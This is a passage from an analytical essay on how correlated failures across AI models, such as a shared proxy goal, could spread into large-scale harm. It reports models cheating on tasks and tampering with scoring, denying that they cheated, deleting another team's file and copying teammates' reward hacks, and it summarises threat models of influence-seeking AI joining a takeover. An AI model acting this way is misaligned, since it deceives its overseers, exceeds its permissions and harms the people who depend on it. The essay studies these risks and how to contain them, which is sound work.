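at least one flawed: 0.05ρ + 0.226(1 − ρ)

all five flawed: 0.05ρ + 0.0000003(1 − ρ).

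| Correlation ρ | At least one flawed | All five flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 0.01 | 22.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 20.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.01 hardly affects the first figure but makes the second about 1,600 times larger, so 3 in 10 million is not a credible estimate for real models. Even at a correlation of 0.5, however, the chance that all five models have the flaw is only half the chance that a single model has it.

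The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all five fail. In the table, a common influence either fully determines whether all the models are flawed or has no effect. It might instead raise or lower every model's chance of a flaw by degrees. If those chances follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for uncertain probabilities, a correlation of 0.1 gives about a 1 in 6,300 chance that all five are flawed, compared with 1 in 200 in the table. Most studies compare models two at a time, which is not enough to tell these cases apart.

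The comparison also assumes that a single model would be no safer than each of the five. If one developer with everyone's combined safety budget could cut the chance of a flaw to 1%, using that one model would make a market-wide failure less likely than using the five once ρ exceeded about 0.2.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers tried to reduce failures by using several different programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more fail on only about 3 inputs in a million.

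In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version.

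The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked their outputs against those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Suppose each of the 21 programs that ever failed had done so on 1% of inputs, which is more often than any of them did. If they had failed independently, the chance of exactly eight failing on the same input anywhere in the million tests would have been less than 1 in 50,000.

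Knight and Leveson had expected people to make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when working alone. The programmers in their experiment gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

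Separate versions can still be useful, but engineers must allow for shared errors when they estimate reliability. Some systems used a second version to detect errors rather than to override them by vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. A hospital could send an order to a member of staff whenever two purchasing models disagree about it. That would catch hoarding by one model but not by both, and in a shortage it might produce more disagreements than the staff could handle.

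Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, so people have begun to experiment with the method again. Programs written by copies of one model would be even less independent than the students' programs, which came from 27 different people.

### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

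On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

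Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared basic architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where the fitted rate of agreement rose from about 60% to 74% when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buyers would most want to combine the most accurate models, but those are the most likely to share their remaining mistakes.

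The same pattern makes models less reliable at grading each other's answers, which is a common form of checking. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given them too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A different model is probably still a better checker than another copy of the same model, since most of the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied were specific to one model. The questions in that study were not multiple choice, which leaves more room for two models to give different wrong answers.

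The 60% figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, so it is not an estimate of ρ. Both rates affect the risk of a shared disaster. If a shortage caused two purchasing models to err, but one ordered too much and the other too little, their mistakes would partly cancel out.

### How much agreement is too much?

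Two unrelated models can both fail on a question simply because it is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that estimates of monoculture depend heavily on how researchers account for question difficulty. Garg also worked on the earlier study.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones, and on any given question their errors are independent. Each model is wrong 40% of the time overall, so an analyst who considers only overall accuracy expects both to be wrong on 16% of questions. Both are actually wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. The analyst finds a correlation of 0.375 between the models' errors and may call it monoculture, but the correlation disappears after adjusting for difficulty.

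Jo and colleagues made this adjustment with a model from psychological testing, called item response theory. It gives the chance that model j answers item i correctly as

Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i),

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i shows how easy the item is, a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Any agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as excess. On both leaderboards, most of the correlation disappeared once they included difficulty, and some of it became slightly negative.

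Low correlation after adjusting for question difficulty does not prove that models are independent, because the difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the formula treats the questions in it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated to one another, but their estimated correlation rose as the researchers added other companies' models. The same happened with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They could not determine whether the Helm models agree because the questions are hard or because the models share blind spots.

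For somebody worried about a disaster, the unadjusted figure is often more useful. If every model orders badly in a shortage, the warehouses are empty whether the models failed because their training was similar or because shortages are hard to handle. The adjusted figure matters when deciding what to do. If models fail together because they learned from similar data, a developer with different data might avoid the failure, but if the situation is simply hard, a sixth model will probably fail too, and a rule that caps orders would be a better safeguard.

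In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with noise added.

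However, the measure produces a high correlation almost by itself. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two people choose forecasts that have nothing to do with each other or with the facts, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half the answers turn out to be yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is

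0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason in similar ways. The comparison with people would be fair only if researchers measured both groups the same way on similar questions.

Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the bias. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. People who form their own views may therefore add more variety than another model would. Spiro found no clear sign that these users had adopted the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

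### Do different models share dispositions?

Exam questions and forecasts measure wrong answers, but a model with a proxy goal may be able to give the right answer and still act on the proxy. Two models could miss the same chemistry questions and still behave differently in a shortage. No study has measured how often separately trained commercial models learn the same proxy goal. Tests of cheating are probably the closest substitute, because they measure the behavior of capable models.

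The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated while doing ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file another team was still using.

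| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, far too wide a gap for the models to share one disposition. Knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict its rate, since both the 8.0% and the 62.8% are from Google models. The figures are imprecise, though. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The models' ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, so a buyer cannot pick one model that is safest in every respect.

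When two models fail at different rates, the lower rate limits how often they can fail together. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs, it and Gemini 3.8 Flash can't both cheat in more than 0.8%, and the correlation between them can be at most about 0.07. But those few cases might all come from one scenario in which every model is prone to cheat. This wouldn't be visible in average rates. Researchers could look for such overlaps in the results Gray Swan also publishes for each test environment.

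Other tests found more similarity. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists cheating rates that ranged only from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs of each model. The models looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the task and searched the testing software for answers.

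Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and found that all but one cheated under ordinary instructions. A stern warning, with a list of forbidden methods and a threat of failure, lowered the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the same kind of instruction increased cheating in four models. The same change can thus push different models in opposite directions, which would rarely happen with copies of one model.

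Nearly all these models cheat to some extent, which may be because developers train them in similar ways. Companies often train models with automatic checks, and when a check works properly, aiming to pass it earns the same reward as aiming to do the task. That would make cheating a good example of a proxy goal. But if some checks also reward cheating, the feedback is wrong, and the fault is a badly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralization. Models that deny having cheated also don't fit the description of non-deceptive failure well. The tests therefore show that some models have a stronger tendency to cheat than others, but not how much their hidden proxy goals differ.

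A model's rate of cheating may also change when it works alongside others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six advanced models and 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

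If cheats also spread between different models, a firm that puts a well-behaved model and a poorly behaved one on the same team cannot assume that each will cheat only as often as it did alone. The firm would do better to keep the two models' work records separate, at least until somebody has checked the first results.

### Same training, different luck

Even models trained in almost the same way can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "the nurse helped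 the pilot" does not imply "the pilot helped the nurse". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

Changing only the random seed had produced models that dealt differently with sentences the training data did not settle. The option-A shortcut that Mishra and colleagues studied also varied between training runs. A developer could use this variation by training a purchasing model several times and deploying more than one of the results, although ordinary test scores would not show which versions hoard.

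But such luck may matter less as models grow. In 2020, Yang and colleagues and, separately, Adlam and Pennington found that differences between networks trained on different samples of data first rise with size, then shrink once the networks are large enough to fit their training data exactly. Other researchers think that neural networks favour simple rules even before training begins. If so, large models from different developers may all learn the simplest rule that fits the data, which could be one as simple as "never let stock fall below target".

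Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors supports the same conclusion. The argument applies less strongly to distinguishing situations, because most of this research measured predictions on test data that resemble the training data. The 100 versions of BERT were also nearly identical by that measure. Whether differences between models shrink may also depend on having the right amount of data for the size of the network, and nobody knows how different two models must remain to have different goals.

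### Why firms choose the same model

Firms might not choose different models even if everyone would benefit from it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

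In a small example of the problem, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either of two firms. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed number below 1. That number is 0.5 for a firm's own evaluator and 0.46 for the algorithm, so the algorithm is slightly better. It puts the best candidate first about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for an evaluator. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

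| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 6.18 each, although each would have got 6.21 if both had kept their own evaluators. If a shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas an independent second ranking gives the candidate another chance.

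Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, however accurate two competing firms' own evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt and that will leave both worse off. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice. The second is that the firm choosing second does better if its competitor's ranking was less accurate.

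The shared algorithm lowers the quality of hiring even in ordinary times, without a port closure or other shock. But the theorem guarantees only that some algorithm has this effect. In the example, the loss is about 0.5%, and a perfect algorithm would raise each firm's average to 7.5. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare.

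A firm that picks a slightly worse model for the sake of variety bears the full loss in performance, while much of the benefit, a lower risk of correlated failure, goes to others. This gives firms less reason to diversify. The existing concentration among AI suppliers is consistent with firms responding to that incentive, although the cost of building advanced models would also explain it.

### A defence of monoculture

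Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of algorithmic monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They warn against relying on the analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy the only crop planted. They also find most of the several objections they examine to a shared hiring algorithm weaker than they look.

The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that anyone it ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. With three candidates and two jobs, one person always misses out. A shared algorithm can rank the three in 6 ways, and a given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate is jobless in 12, so the chance is one in three either way.

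Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring seems to support the critics. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a language model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had instead chosen applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to somebody who does not get hired. Some of the applicants who got no interview may also have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them was correct.

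The defence does not carry over well to the purchasing example. In hiring, a candidate whom one firm passes over is available to the next, so a mistake mainly changes who gets a job. When a million copies hoard, their mistakes add up, and no fixed total limits them. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that the answer changes in a case closer to a hidden flaw in every model, where every available algorithm is known to be extremely biased against some group. Sharing one algorithm is then certain to shut out a whole group, while using a mixture may not.

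They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information, because it cannot combine several independent judgments or try out unfamiliar kinds of candidate. They suggest building variety into the algorithm with an ensemble, which runs several models on each decision and combines the results. Everybody could then use the same system without relying on a single model. They are unsure whether this is practical.

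Suppose that five models, each with an independent 5% chance of a flaw, vote on every decision. The ensemble goes wrong only if at least three of them are flawed, which has a chance of about 0.12%. For disasters that need only one bad system, this is much lower than the 23% risk when each firm uses a different one of the five models. For empty warehouses, the ensemble raises the risk from 0.003% to about 0.12%, because three hoarding models would be enough to make every firm hoard, while separate use required four. That is still far below the 5% risk with a single model. Running five models for each decision would also cost about five times as much as running one.

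Hedden and Raghavan also argue in favour of monoculture that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every result comes from one algorithm. The same is true of a shared fault in a purchasing model, which one team can repair for everybody if somebody notices it and the repair works.

### Training models to fail separately

If variety doesn't arise by itself, developers could try to create it. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

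With plenty of data, a developer can give each model a separate share. If a model trained on one share has a chance q of being wrong about a particular case, the chance that t such models are all wrong is

qᵗ.

If three models each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Training three models takes more data than training one, unless each model is trained on less data, which makes it less accurate.

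Cohen and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes get a similar benefit by training several times on the same data. Whether this works depends on why a model fails. Another run with a new random seed may succeed if the failure was due to bad luck in the training procedure, but every run will tend to make the same mistake if the data are unrepresentative.

Cohen and colleagues therefore use a "replicable" learner, a training procedure that usually produces the same model from two different samples of data as long as the random seed is the same. Because the sample hardly affects the result, any remaining failures must depend mostly on the seed, which the developer can change as often as needed. They proved that the chance of all k models failing on a case then shrinks exponentially as k grows, at a rate that depends on how replicable the learner is and how often a single run fails on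 that case.

The proof covers models that choose between two answers, such as whether to approve a loan. It also assumes that the cases a model is used on after training come from the same distribution as the training data. Neither assumption holds for a general-purpose model in a changing world. Ordinary training of large neural networks is not guaranteed to be replicable either.

The paper's second main result concerns training data that lack something important. Suppose 1 in 1,000 qualified applicants belongs to an unusual group. A training sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of including no one from that group, and all the models trained on it may then reject every member of the group. The chance falls to 0.7% with 5,000 examples and to 0.09% with 7,000. More data is the only general fix for this kind of failure, because training with new seeds adds no information about people missing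 from the sample.

If no shortage occurred in the period the data cover, more data from that period won't include one. Five developers who train on separate data from the same years of plentiful supply, with new seeds, may still get five models that keep stock above target. Some models might happen to learn a better rule, as some of BERT's 100 versions did. To avoid relying on luck, a developer has to put shortages into the training data, or at least test each model on simulated shortages and deploy those that respond differently.

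## Whether a shared failure without deception could become a catastrophe

In the purchasing example, the warehouses would refill once factories caught up. Patients might die in the meantime, but society would recover. A catastrophe requires severe and lasting harm. The best-known account of how correlated failures could cause a catastrophe ends in a collapse that people can never reverse.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

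*What failure looks like* describes training as a search through a vast number of possible models, in which developers keep those that score well. Some of these models may be influence-seeking, meaning that they act to expand their own power over events. A capable model of this kind would also score well, because performing well would get it deployed and trusted. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such models, but found it very plausible that this would happen by default.

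At first these systems earn money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. A few fail in alarming ways, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. If people are good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Meanwhile people hand over more work to machines, until society could not recover if many of the machines failed together.

Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack pushes a few automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures make the disturbance larger, which pushes more systems outside their training conditions, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a period like this because that is when recovery would first become impossible.

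Influence-seeking systems also have a reason to misbehave at that moment. They benefit from cooperating with human institutions while those institutions are strong, but once a collapse looks likely, they may gain more by securing influence over whatever comes next. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, compares this to a revolt or a coup. If a system gets 1 for behaving well, 10 for joining a successful takeover and 0 for joining a failed one, it gains by joining when the chance of success is above 10%. That chance depends on how many others join, so there can be two stable outcomes: no system rebels, or they all do. A war that weakens human control could move the world from the first outcome to the second. Christiano described his conclusions as speculative and put the probability of such outcomes in the "tens of percent".

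### The same cascade without influence-seekers

Now suppose no system seeks influence. A country's firms use copies of one model to buy supplies, dispatch trucks and schedule repairs to the power grid. In training, the model learned to meet whatever target it was given. In ordinary years, meeting the target also served the purpose behind it.

A storm closes a port and brings down power lines. The purchasing copies hoard parts. The dispatch copies have a target of 95% on-time deliveries, so they turn down deliveries that might be late, including most of those to the damaged region. The repair copies have a target for the number of faults cleared each day, so they send crews to hundreds of small faults and leave the main transmission lines, each of which would take a week to repair. The region stays without power, its factories stop, and parts become scarcer everywhere.

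Most of Christiano's cascade could still happen without deception. Systems can encounter conditions unlike those in training, fail, and disrupt one another without seeking power. But the copies would not time their failure for when society is weakest. They would fail whenever a shock took them outside their training conditions, although a large enough shock may also weaken society. Their mistakes also need not add up to a loss of human control, since no copy is aiming for one.

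The two scenarios differ most after the failure. In Christiano's, people would face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of, and he thinks this separates it from an ordinary accident. Without influence-seekers, people would face a wrecked supply chain and badly trained software. The government could tell firms to switch the software off, and the copies would not resist.

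During Christiano's 2023 talk, an audience member suggested that a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed. Christiano found that plausible but called it "maybe small potatoes" for a talk about humanity losing control altogether. Another audience member raised the failure of every PID controller, a simple device that holds a machine at a set temperature, pressure or speed. Christiano agreed that the simultaneous failure of a common technology could be deadly, but thought the striking claim was instead that AI systems might want to take over.

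A shared failure without deception is therefore a more plausible cause of mass death than of permanent loss of control. To have lasting effects, it must destroy something irreplaceable, spread so far that society cannot restart, or leave people unable either to keep using the model or to do without it.

### Damage that nobody can undo

Suppose copies of one model manage storage for a million organisations. The developers want the model to free space without losing anything important, but it learns the rule "keep a fifth of every disk free". In ordinary months, deleting temporary files is enough to meet both goals. Then malicious software spreads, encrypting the organisations' files and filling their disks with unusable data. The temporary files run out, so the copies of the model delete the largest files nobody has opened lately, which are the backups the organisations now need.

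A shared failure without deception could be catastrophic only if the copies had permission to do something permanent and the trigger reached many of them before anyone could respond. There would also have to be no separate safeguard to stop them, and whatever they destroyed would have to be vital and irreplaceable. If each copy takes 20 minutes to delete its organisation's backups and the developer takes four hours to react, the developer is too late. But if the storage system holds deleted files for seven days before erasing them, the organisations lose almost nothing. Backups kept offline would also survive.

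Several of these conditions have occurred separately. CrowdStrike's file crashed millions of computers before the company withdrew it, but technicians could repair the machines. An AI agent deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's tests, but that was a single agent. Some people died after mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though nobody knows how many would have lived if they hadn't used it. None of these cases combined speed, scale and the permanent loss of something society depends on.

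Even prominent sceptics accept that such an accident is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can manage AI with much the same methods as earlier technologies, but they accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophically widespread data loss. They think the concentration of power that put one agent in that position would be a bigger problem than the risk of an accident.

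Losing data would not by itself kill large numbers of people. Mass deaths would be more likely if the copies controlled drug doses, water treatment or weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it needs separate study, so their general optimism does not cover some of the systems that could do permanent harm fastest.

### A cascade through dependent systems

Deliveries need electricity, and power stations need deliveries of fuel and parts. Suppose that each 1% of deliveries lost costs *a*% of the power supply, and each 1% of power lost costs *b*% of deliveries. If a storm stops 10% of deliveries, the loss eventually grows to

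10% / (1 − ab),

as long as ab is below 1. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, deliveries end up 13% below normal. If both are 0.9, the loss is about 53%. When ab reaches 1, the loss keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

A shared model could raise both numbers at once, for example if its copies hoard the parts that power stations need and refuse to send trucks into areas without power. But one buffer can limit the whole loop. If *b* rises to 1.5 but fuel reserves keep *a* at 0.3, the total loss is only about 18%. The power company can keep more fuel without knowing anything about the model.

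A large loss must also last to become a catastrophe. This could happen if it continues after people's stocks of food, fuel and medicine run out, or if restarting requires something the cascade has taken away. For instance, repair crews may need phones and pumped fuel to restore the power that phones and fuel pumps run on.

The San Francisco blackout briefly produced a small loop of this kind. Stalled Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to the fire that had caused the blackout, but no wider collapse followed. Anthropic's experiments show that AI systems can also create such loops among themselves, as agents flooded a shared queue or sabotaged one another. But we cannot tell from these incidents how large *a* and *b* would be in a national economy that relied on AI.

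Christiano described a future in which the damage from a shared failure might be large. AI systems would run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code and make most trades. Other AI systems would do most of the monitoring because people would be too slow. The systems meant to stop a cascade of failures could then fail too. In early 2023, Christiano thought that people would probably be fine even if every deep learning system turned on them at once, but he was judging the AI of the time, before the spread of agents.

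### Unable to use the model or do without it

Suppose copies of the purchasing model place most of a country's hospital orders, and conditions change so that 20,000 of those orders a day are harmful. If the hospitals switch the model off, staff initially leave 50,000 orders a day unplaced. As they relearn the work, the shortfall halves every 30 days. The total number of missed orders is then

50,000 × 30 / ln 2 ≈ 2.2 million.

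Assuming a harmful order does as much damage as a missing one, the hospitals should keep using the model only if they expect a repair within about 108 days. Many people could die either way. But the dilemma eventually ends, because people learn to place orders and developers train new models.

For the harm to be lasting, the new conditions must persist and the model must remain without an adequate replacement until the damage is permanent. Earlier versions and competing models must have the same fault or too little capacity, and there must be too few skilled people to take over. Repairs might also depend on the faulty model, for example if the developer uses it to write and test the code for its successor.

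Competition could keep a government from switching the model off even if its people could manage without it. *What failure looks like* includes a slower scenario in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported crime or wealth on paper, while the things people care about get worse. Some countries may try to stop this, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People may not agree that anything has gone wrong, because many of them do get richer for a while. The systems eventually manipulate people, so only the early stages of this scenario fit a failure without deception.

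Some of the conditions have already appeared on a small scale. OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that was also sycophantic, and Waymo's older software had the same trouble with construction zones. Firms have a financial reason to let manual skills lapse. But none of these cases left a society unable to stop using a faulty model. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways, and the models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 were too new for many customers to depend on them.

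### Why people might contain the failure

There is a good case that people would stop a failure without deception before it became a catastrophe. Part of that case comes from Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which examines AI systems motivated mainly by doing well in training and evaluation. A reward-seeker, for example, pursues a high reward for its current task. Redwood contrasts these systems with a "classic schemer", whose copies all share one long-term goal that requires control over the world's resources.

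A fitness-seeker is usually much less ambitious. People may give up almost nothing by providing what it wants, so it has less reason to fight them. Its copies also want different things. One reward-seeking copy would report another's misconduct if that earned it a reward, since it gets nothing from the other's success. A fitness-seeker also tends to misbehave early and visibly, because the current task is its only chance to get what it wants and it may not care about being caught later.

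These points apply to the purchasing copies too, although keeping stock above target differs from seeking reward. Each copy's goal is to have 300 units in one firm's storeroom. Controlling the government would not serve that goal, and neither would helping a copy at another firm, which is competing for the same parts. If its manager asks what it is doing, it answers truthfully.

The usual way of introducing technology should also expose many faults. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a system has to work reliably in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with more important ones. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

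Many protections work against a fault that gets through even if nobody understands it. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit. They also suggest giving systems only the access they need and making their actions reversible. In the purchasing example, firms normally order 10 million units a day. A circuit breaker that halted automated buying at 20 million would limit the first day's hoarding to 10 million units, a tenth of the suppliers' stock.

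But the limit has to suit how the failure develops. If news of the port closure reached firms at an even rate over 30 days, the copies would order only 5 million extra units a day. Total orders would stay at 15 million a day, the circuit breaker would never trip, and the warehouses would be empty in 20 days. Suppliers would need a second limit based on how much stock was left.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose an approach they call resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. It includes early warning systems, requirements to report harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They think these measures would help however AI develops. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because a weakness in one model could then affect every product built on it. As a precedent, they cite the worms (self-spreading malicious programs)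 that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Others have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Writing for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country should judge AI by the benefits left after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposes an emergency response and better preparation of infrastructure and institutions. After a failure without deception, preparation would probably matter more than the emergency response, because no opponent would be trying to undo repairs.

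Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements could settle which. A catastrophe from a shared proxy goal is also speculative in this sense. Models do learn proxy goals, and common faults do reach millions of machines, but it remains uncertain whether enough of the conditions for a catastrophe would ever coincide.

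### When small failures give too little warning

The case for containment relies heavily on small failures coming first and leading to repairs. Suppose small shocks, such as regional port closures, are *k* times as frequent as large ones. Each small shock has a chance *c* of leading to a repair that would also work in a large one. If shocks arrive at random, the chance that the first large shock finds the fault still there is

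1 / (1 + kc).

| Small shocks per large shock | c = 10% | c = 50% | c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 67% | 53% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 9% | 2% | 1% |

When small shocks are frequent and people learn from them, the fault will probably be fixed in time. But some triggers may have no small version. For instance, a model's first distinguishing situation might come during a war between major powers, and *k* would then be close to zero.

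Testing a system in less important jobs has the same limitation. The fault in Narayanan and Kapoor's example robot would show on its first errand, because every trip to a shop involves traffic laws and other people's property. But the purchasing model could work perfectly for years in a small firm, then in a large one and then in a hospital, as long as supplies stayed plentiful.

A small failure can be falsely reassuring. If 60% of firms use the purchasing model when a port closes, its copies order 90 million extra units. The warehouses hold 100 million, so no customer goes short. People may conclude that the system copes well with port closures and let the model's share rise to 80%. At the next closure, the copies order 120 million extra units and empty the warehouses. The only sign of danger after the first closure was the remaining stock, which had fallen to 10 million units.

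The failure also doesn't require the copies to cooperate. The purchasing copies empty the warehouses while competing with one another. Their narrow goals keep them from conspiring against people, but don't keep a million of them from separately deciding to hoard.

Those goals may also become less narrow. Redwood Research warns that if developers reward a model for the success of its whole deployment, the model may come to treat the deployment as a single task. Its copies would then have a reason to work together. Redwood also thinks fitness-seekers far more capable than people would probably take control eventually, because that may be the most reliable way to secure even a modest goal. By then, however, the copies would no longer be accepting correction.

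### Noticing a fault and acting on it

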